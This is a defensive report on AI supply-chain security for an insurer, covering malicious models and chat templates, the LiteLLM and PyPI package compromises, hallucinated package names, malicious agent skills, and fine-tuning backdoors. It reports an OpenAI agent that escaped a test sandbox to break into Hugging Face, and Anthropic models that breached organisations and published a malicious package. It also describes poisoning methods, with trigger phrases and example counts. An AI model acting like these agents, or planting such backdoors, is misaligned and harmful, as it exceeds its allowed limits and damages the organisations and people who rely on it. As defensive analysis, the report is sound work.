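Published accounts disagree about when Hugging Face removed the models. ThreatRoundup, in an article dated 2 December, lists them as still online on 27 November, as they were when malspark published its findings. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had already disabled all five. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news article, dates the removal to 29 November.

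Faisal reported the removal on 28 November, so Hugging Face most likely disabled the models on 27 or 28 November. The later date, 29 November, may be when the Hong Kong reporter checked. Both articles give the same final count of 2,807 downloads, which suggests that they describe the same removal. The often-repeated figure of 2,428 is therefore the count when malspark reported the models, and 379 more downloads followed. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library on 28 November.

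Neither count measures infections. One person can download a model several times, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would start it. Even after that date, users had to run the suggested command to be infected.

A company that had pinned its copy to an earlier revision would not have received the new templates, but pinning would not have protected someone who first downloaded a model on 27 November.

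### Changing the behaviour without touching the weights

The two templates from Mir2k are examples of a wider problem. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) covers attacks in which the code around a model, called the wrapper, changes the model's behavior while the weights and their hash stay the same. A wrapper can include the template, the script that builds each prompt, and any program that alters the answer before the user sees it.

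Suppose one of the insurer's engineers copies a prompt-building script from a public example. The script recognises invoices from one repairer and adds a line to the prompt saying that a senior handler has already approved the claim. The assistant then drafts approvals for that repairer. If the insurer suspects the model and recomputes the hash of its weights, the hash will match and the supplier's signature will be valid, because the supplier's files have not changed.

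Whether a hash would expose a changed template depends on the file format. A GGUF file includes its template, so any edit changes the file's hash. With safetensors, the template is normally stored outside the weights file, so editing it leaves the hash of the weights file unchanged, but a signature over the complete folder would expose the edit. None of these checks would catch the engineer's script, which was never part of the supplier's release.

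A malware scanner would probably also miss the added line, because it is ordinary English and calls no dangerous function. Even a behavioural test can miss it if the tester sends questions straight to the model. The insurer should run its tests through the same template, scripts and settings that its claims handlers use, and record a hash of each in its bill of materials.

### The dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

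In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, which processes uploaded datasets on its own servers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the dataset used a remote-code loader and a template in a configuration file to run code on one of these servers.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) revises the description of the first route. The intruder used a feature of HDF5, a format for large tables of data, that lets a file refer to data stored in another file. When the loader followed the reference, it returned files from the worker's disk, including passwords, access tokens and the worker's source code. This route did not need to run hostile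 code, so a scan for executable instructions would have found nothing. The other route did run code, through a Jinja template that the worker processed.

The intruder used the worker to gain control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It read five customer datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions for a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face found no changes to public models or datasets. It closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

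Hugging Face recognised early on that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion but did not know whose it was. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that OpenAI's own models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

An outside dataset therefore needs the same care as an outside model. The insurer should prefer plain formats such as CSV or JSON, which contain only text and values, and avoid datasets that come with their own loading program. It should also not open any outside dataset on a machine that holds passwords. The intruder would have gained far less from reading the worker's files if the worker had held no credentials.

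### Five malicious models or 51,700

In April 2025, Protect AI, the security company whose scanner also passed the nullifAI models, reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That figure isn't directly comparable to Malspark's five models because the two are counts of different things.

Protect AI counted models with files that its scanner considered risky, including files that could run code when loaded, though such code may have a legitimate purpose, such as rebuilding an unusual part of the model. Protect AI's total built up over several months of scanning. Malspark looked for programs hidden at the end of GGUF files and for hostile instructions in templates, and counted only the models it judged to be deliberate attacks. Its scan covered the models available on one day, so it left out anything Hugging Face had already removed, such as the models in JFrog's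 report two days earlier.

Totals vary widely, even when they come from the same company. Nguyen and colleagues started their study with 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. This is a third of the earlier figure, probably because the two totals include different grades of warning. JFrog found about 100 models in 2024 that performed hidden actions when loaded, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a repost of an Ars Technica report. JFrog counted 495 malicious models in its 2026 report, according to BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*.

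None of these numbers is the chance that the insurer's next download is hostile. Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but people do not choose models at random, and attackers try to put theirs where people will look. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, reached the top of the trending list. Protect AI's figure is more useful for planning, because the insurer can use it to estimate how often a scanner will raise a warning that somebody has to investigate.

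### How the insurer can open a new model

One engineer can prepare each new model before it goes onto the insurer's internal mirror. Before starting, the engineer checks the signature, or the hashes if there is no signature.

The engineer downloads safetensors files if the publisher offers them and skips any pickle files. If the insurer needs GGUF, the engineer should convert the safetensors release where possible instead of using a stranger's conversion.

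The *trust_remote_code* option should stay off, and the build system should reject any program that turns it on. If a model will not run without its own code, the engineer can wait until Transformers supports the design. If the insurer can't wait, somebody has to read every Python file and pin the revision they read.

**The engineer should scan files with more than one tool.** The tools should look for different things, so one might examine pickle files, another might be ordinary antivirus software, and a third might check GGUF files. Malspark's free tool gguf-radar looks for data after the weights and for suspicious templates, and it can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. The engineer should count a scan as a pass only if it finishes without an error. That rule would have rejected the broken file in ReversingLabs's test, because Picklescan gave an error message. It would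 also have excluded the March 2026 model while any of its scans were still queued.

The engineer reads the template, looking for any text it adds itself and any condition that depends on the user's words. Comparing it with the template in the original supplier's repository makes this much quicker, since a third party who has only compressed a model seldom has a reason to change its template. The insurer can then save the approved version separately and set its software to use that version instead of the one in the GGUF file.

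**Isolated machines for conversion and first load.** If a model is available only as a pickle file, an engineer has to load it once to convert it to safetensors, and should do so on a temporary virtual machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. A different machine downloads the files and copies them to the virtual machine. The engineer keeps PyTorch's loading restrictions on, saves the weights as safetensors, copies out only the new file and deletes the virtual machine. Any model that arrives in another format should also run on an isolated virtual machine like this one before it reaches a server.

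A virtual machine is more suitable than a container for opening untrusted files, because a container shares the host computer's kernel. At Hugging Face, the intruder started on a worker inside a container and then took control of the host machine. The isolated machine must also have no access to model hubs. The hostile code JFrog described sent stolen data to Hugging Face, so allowing access to that site alone would have let the data out.

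If PyTorch blocks a pickle file from loading, switching off its restrictions is risky even on the isolated machine. Hostile code could not steal anything there, but it could alter the weights during the conversion, and the insurer would then put the altered model on its mirror.

Each step has a cost, and each still misses some attacks:

| Step | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safetensors | Some older models are not available in it | Hostile templates, repository code and backdoors in the weights |
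| Refuse remote code | Some new models will not run, or someone has to read their code | Pickle files, templates and flaws in the loading software itself |
| Scan with several tools | Time spent on false alarms, since many flagged files are harmless | New tricks, and tricks that fool all the tools at once, as nullifAI did |
| Read the template | Perhaps an hour for each model, and less for later versions | A subtle instruction that looks reasonable, and scripts outside the model |
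| Convert and first load in isolation | A spare machine, some delay, and files that no longer match the supplier's hashes | Code that waits, or that stays inactive on a virtual machine |

The program hidden in the Mir2k models checked for signs of a virtual machine before doing anything else. A first run with no suspicious behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Isolation is still useful because it leaves any hidden code that runs with no sensitive data to steal and no way to send data out.

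Converted files, like the edited chat template, need a new signature from the insurer. If the engineer also quantizes the model, any later test of its behaviour should use the quantized copy. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack on GGUF quantization in which a model seems harmless at full precision but becomes malicious once quantized.

For a well-known model in safetensors format, these checks might take an engineer half a day. The insurer has to repeat them for each new revision, even if only a template has changed. If the template is in a separate file and the hashes of all the other files still match, the engineer only has to read the new template, which takes minutes. An update like Mir2k's would take longer because it changes the hash of the whole GGUF file, so the engineer would have to recheck the entire file.

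## Installing and updating software libraries

The insurer can spend half a day checking a model that it replaces a few times a year. It can't do the same for software libraries, because its build process downloads them 40 times a day. Any of those downloads may contain new code from people the insurer has never dealt with.

In 2026 attackers twice published malicious releases of the routing library LiteLLM. Such a library needs the passwords for every model supplier a company uses, and often a database password. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

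### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The first attack began in a different tool, Trivy, a free scanner made by Aqua Security that developers use to find known flaws in their software. Trend Micro (2026) points out that a scanner is a good target because it has to read almost everything in the environment it scans, including passwords. In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a badly configured automated process in Trivy's code repository on GitHub and stole an access token.

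Aqua disclosed that breach on 1 March and replaced its passwords and tokens, but not all at once. The company, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), explained that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the replacements.

On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds. A tag is a label such as "v1", and whoever controls the repository can point it at different code. Projects that had chosen an old version by its tag therefore received the malicious one.

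LiteLLM's build process ran the Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses that let the malicious release of Trivy compromise LiteLLM itself. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the build used the malicious release. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The scanner could therefore read a token that only the last step needed.

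At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed by 1.82.8 at 10:52. They uploaded both files directly, without going through LiteLLM's build process or changing its source code, so reading the code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack.

The two versions contained the same kind of malware but started it differently. In version 1.82.7, the code was in a file that ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a small file of a type that Python reads every time it starts. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing this version was enough for the malware to run, even if no program ever used LiteLLM.

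The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and SSH keys, which give access to other servers. It encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but did not belong to the project. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the malware also tried to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster and to install a backdoor that would fetch more code later.

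A programming error in the malware exposed the LiteLLM compromise. A code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM on the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the malware started a new copy of Python, which read the startup file and started another copy, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and published his findings. The attackers then flooded the public discussion with automated comments and used a stolen maintainer account to close it, according to Integrity360 (2026).

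### How long the malicious versions were available

Published figures for the exposure range from about 40 minutes to more than five hours. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because PyPI runs the registry and has the records, and the other known times fit its account. A forty-minute window would have ended at 11:19, but McMahon found the malware at 11:48 and then downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI to confirm it. PyPI received the first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the package at about 13:11.

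The longer figures probably include time after the quarantine, when nobody could install the malicious files from PyPI. LiteLLM tells users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00, a period of 5 hours and 21 minutes. By 16:00, its staff and PyPI had deleted the files. The later cut-off is still sensible for a company checking its own systems, because a private mirror or a stored copy could have kept supplying the files.

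### Who installed them

During those two and a half hours, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million downloads a week, about 1,700 a minute. It concluded that 40–50% of all installations were unpinned, meaning the installer took whatever version was newest.

Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM has published a victim count. Download counts don't show how many victims there were, because automated builds like the insurer's can make one company account for thousands of downloads, and security researchers download malware too. The best evidence so far comes from the stolen data. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive taken in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's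 *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Some of these companies may never have installed LiteLLM, since a company's domain might appear in the archive because one of its suppliers had a password for its systems.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a similar number of organisations and adds that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated and does not explain how the pipelines were counted, so the pipeline figure deserves little weight.

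Many of those affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Frameworks for building AI agents often depend on it, as do tools that connect models to other software. Such a framework usually accepts a range of LiteLLM versions, such as "1.60 or later", and the installer picks the newest one in the range. A company that fixed the exact version of the framework could still receive LiteLLM 1.82.8 if it had not also fixed the versions of the framework's dependencies.

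Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected. Its developers had specified exact versions of everything inside it, so the image did not change when the new release appeared on PyPI.

### Five builds at the insurer

The insurer's build process downloads the newest version of its routing library every 36 minutes. If a malicious release of that library stayed up for three hours, the insurer would produce

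180 ÷ 36 = 5 infected builds.

With PyPI's more exact figure of 152 minutes, the answer is four or five. Builds after the quarantine would probably fail, because PyPI blocked every version of LiteLLM for a time, not only the two malicious ones. Those failures might be the first thing the insurer's engineers noticed.

The first infected build does most of the harm, because it can steal every password on the build server. The other four mainly add to the number of container images that somebody has to find and delete. Building less often would reduce the chance of any infection. A company that built once a day at a random time would have a 12.5% chance of building during a three-hour window, whereas the insurer is certain to build during any window longer than 36 minutes.

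### Other ways into a package

Three days later, TeamPCP published two malicious releases of another Python library, Telnyx, which is used for telephone services. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine them. Datadog Security Labs stresses that both attacks compromised genuine projects. Most malware on PyPI is instead found in new packages whose names resemble popular ones, which a careful engineer has some chance of spotting.

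In two earlier cases, attackers used other methods to get malicious code to users of a genuine AI library. One, in December 2022, targeted PyTorch, whose daily test releases needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an outsider did and uploaded a malicious package. Installers that looked on both sites chose the PyPI version. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the test release for Linux also received a program that could copy SSH keys and files from their home directories. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected, and its maintainers later renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

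The insurer has the same weakness if it writes its own libraries and gives them names that nobody has registered on PyPI. It can configure its installer to use only an internal registry, so that the installer no longer chooses between that registry and PyPI.

In December 2024, an outsider attacked Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, by proposing a change to the project on GitHub and hiding commands in the branch name. The project's automatic processes ran the commands, which let the attacker corrupt stored files that the release process later used. Ultralytics then built and published two releases containing a program that mined cryptocurrency. The first remained available for about 12 hours. Two days later the attacker published two more, using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

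In May 2026, attackers put malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages on public registries (LiteLLM, 2026). One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library for calling the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM's users were safe this time because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the library.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after March, LiteLLM's developers stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, began signing their container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to approve releases. The attackers of 21 October bypassed all of these measures.

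The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the analysis the company published two days later. In May somebody had put a file containing the master key to an internal LiteLLM system in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. From there the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers.

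Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen account to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another to approve it. The attacker had also changed the release process to take its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. LiteLLM's own systems built, signed and published the malicious package.

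PyPI quarantined the release after about 100 minutes. The infected container images remained available for roughly two and a half hours, some under general labels such as "latest". Customers who had used the official image and escaped infection in March could therefore be infected in October if they downloaded whatever image the label pointed to.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Socket, another security company, puts normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week. With these figures, the calculation PyPI used in March gives an unpinned share of about 21%, roughly half the earlier figure. More companies may have started pinning their versions after the first attack, but this is weak evidence because the numbers come from different sources and different times of day.

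| Case | How the attacker got in | What users received |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Registered a free name on PyPI | A different package with the expected name |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Hid commands in a proposed change, then used an old token | Releases from the project's own build process, then direct uploads |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stole a publishing token through a security scanner | Direct uploads that did not match the source code |
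| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stole the GitHub accounts of people who could release | A signed release built from a lookalike repository |

### Lock files and hashes

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including transitive dependencies. The installer fetches those versions and stops if a file's hash differs from the listed one. If the insurer had made a lock file on 23 March, it would have listed an earlier version of LiteLLM, and the insurer's builds would not have installed the two malicious versions. The same is true in October, and for Ultralytics.

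The lock file protects the insurer only if it was last updated before the malicious version was released. PyPI calculates each hash from whatever file the publisher uploads, so the hash it displayed for version 1.82.8 matched the malicious file. If an engineer at the insurer had updated the lock file at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious version as the correct one. With locking, the insurer is therefore exposed when it updates its libraries rather than every time it runs a build. If it updates once a week, attackers have one chance a week to reach it instead of 280.

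A hash is more useful when somebody has compared the file it identifies with the source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases, from 1.78.0 onwards, with their source code and published the hashes of those it confirmed were clean.

PyPI warns that the common command *pip freeze* produces only a list of version numbers, which is not a lock file. Tools that run during the build should be locked like the libraries. LiteLLM's container image had fixed versions in March, but its security scanner did not. Components from GitHub, like models, should be listed by full revision identifier rather than by tag, because attackers can move tags.

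Lock files only cover a project, so they would not have helped McMahon, whose code editor installed the package. They also don't guarantee that the old version is available. When PyPI quarantined the whole of LiteLLM, even a build that needed a clean version would have failed. HackerNoon (2026) reports that at one point no version could be downloaded. The insurer can avoid such failures by keeping the packages it uses on the same internal mirror as its models.

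### Waiting before an update

An update is safer if the insurer waits for other people to find any malware first. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, three days in its example. The Python installer uv already supports this, and PyPI's report said that pip, the standard installer, would accept a period in days from version 26.1. An engineer can apply the setting to a whole computer, so it also covers packages that an editor or plugin installs using the same installer.

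Three days would have been ample for most of these cases:

| Malicious release | Time available on PyPI |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 2024 | About 12 hours |
| torchtriton, 2022 | About 5 days |

A three-day waiting period would have allowed the malicious torchtriton package to be installed from about 28 December, during the holidays, when fewer people were looking. Waiting a week would have been long enough to avoid it.

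If everyone waits to install new releases, there are no early users to discover malware, but this matters less as long as somebody is paid to scan those releases. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), several security companies detected the malicious LiteLLM release in October within six minutes of publication. They did so by examining new packages, which doesn't depend on customers installing them. In the March LiteLLM attack, a user raised the alarm after their computer crashed. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) also notes that the published package did not match the source code, a difference that an automatic comparison could have caught without any victims. The lack of early users would matter more with malware that stays inactive for a week and looks harmless until then.

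Delaying security fixes is the more serious drawback. LiteLLM (2026) announced a vulnerability in its proxy server on 29 April and a way to bypass its login on 1 June. Microsoft (2026) has seen attackers break into an internet-facing LiteLLM server, probably through known flaws, then steal its secrets and install cryptocurrency-mining software. For a company with a server like that, waiting three extra days for a fix could easily be riskier than installing a release that has a small chance of being malicious.

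The insurer can apply different rules to security fixes and other updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for automatic updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. An engineer can also skip it by hand, but should then request the exact version that contains the fix. Requesting "the newest version" could install a malicious release that an attacker published an hour earlier.

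How urgent a fix is depends on where the library runs. Only the insurer's own assistant can send requests to its routing library, so most flaws in it can wait three days, but a flaw that someone could exploit by sending in a claims letter needs a faster fix. The insurer should decide whether a fix can wait when the warning arrives. It needs an engineer to read the warnings, because otherwise the waiting period makes every fix late.

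### Short-lived credentials and build provenance

The insurer can't apply the next two defences by itself, because they depend on the library's publishers. It can still use them to choose between libraries and as a rule for packages it publishes internally.

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system replaces the long-lived token. The project tells PyPI in advance which build process may publish its releases. When that process runs, the build platform confirms the process's identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived token. If the system had been in use in March, the malicious scanner would have found no permanent token. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it afterwards.

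Trusted Publishers protect a project against credential thieves who publish from outside its approved build process, as TeamPCP did. They don't help when the attacker controls that process, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Ultralytics was already using Trusted Publishers in 2024, and its first two malicious releases went through them. The next two used an old token, which is why a project also has to cancel any tokens it no longer needs.

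Build provenance is a signed statement of which repository and build process produced a file. PyPI publishes these statements, which it calls digital attestations, for projects that use Trusted Publishers. If attestations show that a library's last 30 releases all came from its usual build process, and the newest release has no attestation, a customer's installer could refuse it. This check would have exposed the direct uploads in March if LiteLLM had been publishing attestations for its earlier releases, but it only moved to Trusted Publishers after the attack.

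LiteLLM's own systems signed the malicious October release, so it would have passed a test for a valid signature. But Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A rule that accepted only BerriAI/litellm would probably have rejected the image. A person could easily have missed the extra hyphen, so a program should make the comparison.

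Even an exact rule would have accepted the first two malicious Ultralytics releases, because their provenance correctly named the repository and build process. The attacker had altered files that the process used. Provenance identifies where a package was built but can't rule out tampering during the build.

### Keeping passwords out of the build

LiteLLM's developers responded to the March attack by planning separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing. A scanner needs access to the code but doesn't need a publishing token. If Trivy had run in an environment without one, TeamPCP would have had to find another way to publish.

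The insurer can divide its own builds in the same way. One machine installs the libraries and assembles the container image. It holds no passwords for production servers and can connect only to the internal mirror. A second machine signs the finished image and sends it to production, but never runs the code inside it. Malware like that in LiteLLM 1.82.8 would run on the first machine, search for credentials and find almost nothing.

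This would have limited the harm from all five infected builds while they were on the build server, but it would not have cleaned the images. Once an infected image started in production, the malware could read the passwords the assistant uses there, such as those for the model suppliers and the policy database. In October the attackers began testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, so a company that found the infected image the next morning would have been too late to replace its credentials before the attackers tried them.

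Splitting the build takes perhaps a few days of engineering work for a company of the insurer's size. Unlike the other defences, it works against malware that everybody else has missed.

### Package names invented by coding models

All these defences depend on the engineer requesting the right package. Engineers increasingly use language models to write their code, and the output sometimes includes instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which nonexistent names models generate can register one on PyPI, so that engineers who follow the instructions install the attacker's package.

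In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models name nonexistent packages when writing code. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and looked up every package the models named. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

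When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented package names appeared every time. An attacker could not guess names invented at random, but can find the recurring ones by asking a popular model some ordinary programming questions, and then register them.

Models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli that did not exist on PyPI. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, registered the name there and uploaded an empty package to test whether people would install it. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though that count probably includes automatic downloads by mirrors and scanners. He also found the same wrong instruction in a public repository belonging to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which is good evidence that people copied the name without checking it.

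The models in these experiments are now more than two years old. Newer ones may invent fewer package names, particularly if they can search a registry before answering. But when an agent installs packages by itself, nobody has the chance to notice an unfamiliar name before installation.

A lock file gives no protection here, because it would record the attacker's package. A waiting period helps only if the attacker registered the name in the last few days. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a new name attracts little attention. The insurer's best defence is to require approval for each new package name, whether a person or an agent requests it. The person approving it should find the package through the project's own documentation and look at its age and history. The insurer adds new libraries far less often than it updates old ones, so approval need not cause much delay.

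### Skills for AI agents

Agents can also install skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular task. A skill for reading invoices might describe the steps and include a small program that extracts the totals. ClawHub is a public site for sharing skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer.

In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported 341 of them, about 12%, as malicious. It linked 335 to a single campaign. Many of these looked like useful tools but told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords.

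Twelve per cent is a far higher share than any count of malicious models on Hugging Face has found, but it describes one new site at one moment, and one group was responsible for nearly all of the malicious skills. Skills are also harder to scan than packages because the harmful part may be a sentence in plain English, as in the hostile chat templates. The insurer should treat a skill as software by keeping a copy on the internal mirror, fixing its version, and having someone read both the instructions and the scripts before an agent can use it.

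AI agents have also published malicious packages. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. One of the models, Mythos 5, put a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The same lock file would keep out such a package whether a person or a model uploaded it.

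## Checking fine-tuning data and retrieval documents

The insurer can pin a library to one version and check who signed a model, but nobody vouches for its 24,500 claims examples, which it gathered itself from letters other people wrote. It therefore has to check those examples and the documents in its retrieval store itself.

### Who can write to the data

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to attack fine-tuning: adding examples to the training data, editing the weights, publishing a malicious adapter, and uploading data to a supplier's fine-tuning service. Most research assumes the attacker adds examples, which several groups at the insurer could do.

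| Who | What they can put in | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who write or label answers | Both the letter and the answer | The insurer can trace their work, if it records who wrote what |
| Claimants and repairers | Letters and invoices | They don't write the decision the model learns from |
| Users who rate the assistant | A preference for one answer over another | They can only choose between answers the assistant gave |
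| Publishers of public datasets | Everything in the dataset | Other users may notice something odd |
| Another model that generates examples | Every answer it writes | The insurer may control its instructions |

Souly and colleagues name contractors as a possible route for attackers but say that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning through the web. Contractors are well placed to plant a backdoor because it needs both a trigger and the answer that should follow, and they can write both.

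A claimant controls only the trigger, but that may sometimes be enough to poison the model. Suppose a repairer prints the same odd code on its invoices for small, honest jobs, and handlers rightly approve them all. The model might learn to associate the code with approval. It might equally learn from the merits of each claim and ignore the code, so this attack would be much less reliable than a contractor's.

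A public dataset can contain poisoned examples, even if it is in a plain format. Its loading program can also run hostile code.

### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, also tested fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

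They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *p* the number of poisoned examples:

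attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*p*)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate in a dataset of 100,000 examples than in one of 1,000. The formula is useful only for showing this trend, because it predicts an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the actual runs required. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the data.

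The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. A company that uses a lower learning rate makes the attack somewhat harder, but it may need more of its own examples to teach the task.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. One poisoned Llama model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. On 100 school science questions, it scored 75%, compared with 95% for the original model. But a model fine-tuned without any poison scored 50%, so a tester who treated a falling score as a sign of poisoning would have been more suspicious of the clean model.

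A model that refuses harmful requests less reliably after fine-tuning hasn't necessarily been poisoned either. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can damage a model's safety training.

### Poison in two training stages

Many suppliers and some companies fine-tune a model on sample answers, then train it on people's preferences between answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who poison both datasets.

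In the first stage, the researchers used 24,500 examples, the same number as the insurer has. Of these, 20,000 were ordinary instructions and 4,500 were harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole dataset) was enough for an attack success rate of over 90%.

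The researchers then continued with clean preference data, and the success rate fell to near zero. A supplier that tested the finished model might conclude that the backdoor had gone. But when the preference data was also poisoned, the backdoor returned. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, after training directly on pairs of answers:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
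|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed amount of poison between the stages. The table supports this only loosely, because the percentages refer to two different datasets. 0.5% of the refusals is 22 or 23 examples, while 1% of the preference pairs may be a very different number. The table does show that a small amount of poison in the first dataset can matter even when it seems to have no effect alone.

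The two kinds of poisoning interacted more strongly under the other common method, which uses a second model to score the answers. Poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs or the refusals alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

The insurer trains its adapter last, so no later stage could remove a backdoor. The relevant figure is therefore the success rate of over 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Even suppliers that do train on preferences should be careful, because Hu's pretraining backdoor survived that kind of training.

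Souly and colleagues deliberately weakened the German backdoor in a GPT-3.5-turbo model by training the model on 100 German questions with English answers, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. This worked because they knew which behaviour to train against, whereas the insurer would first have to discover what its attacker wanted the model to do.

### What a review of 500 examples would find

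At one minute each, the insurer could read a random 500 of its examples in a little over eight hours. If 90 of the 24,500 are poisoned, as in Sanderson's experiment, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 500/24,500)^90 ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

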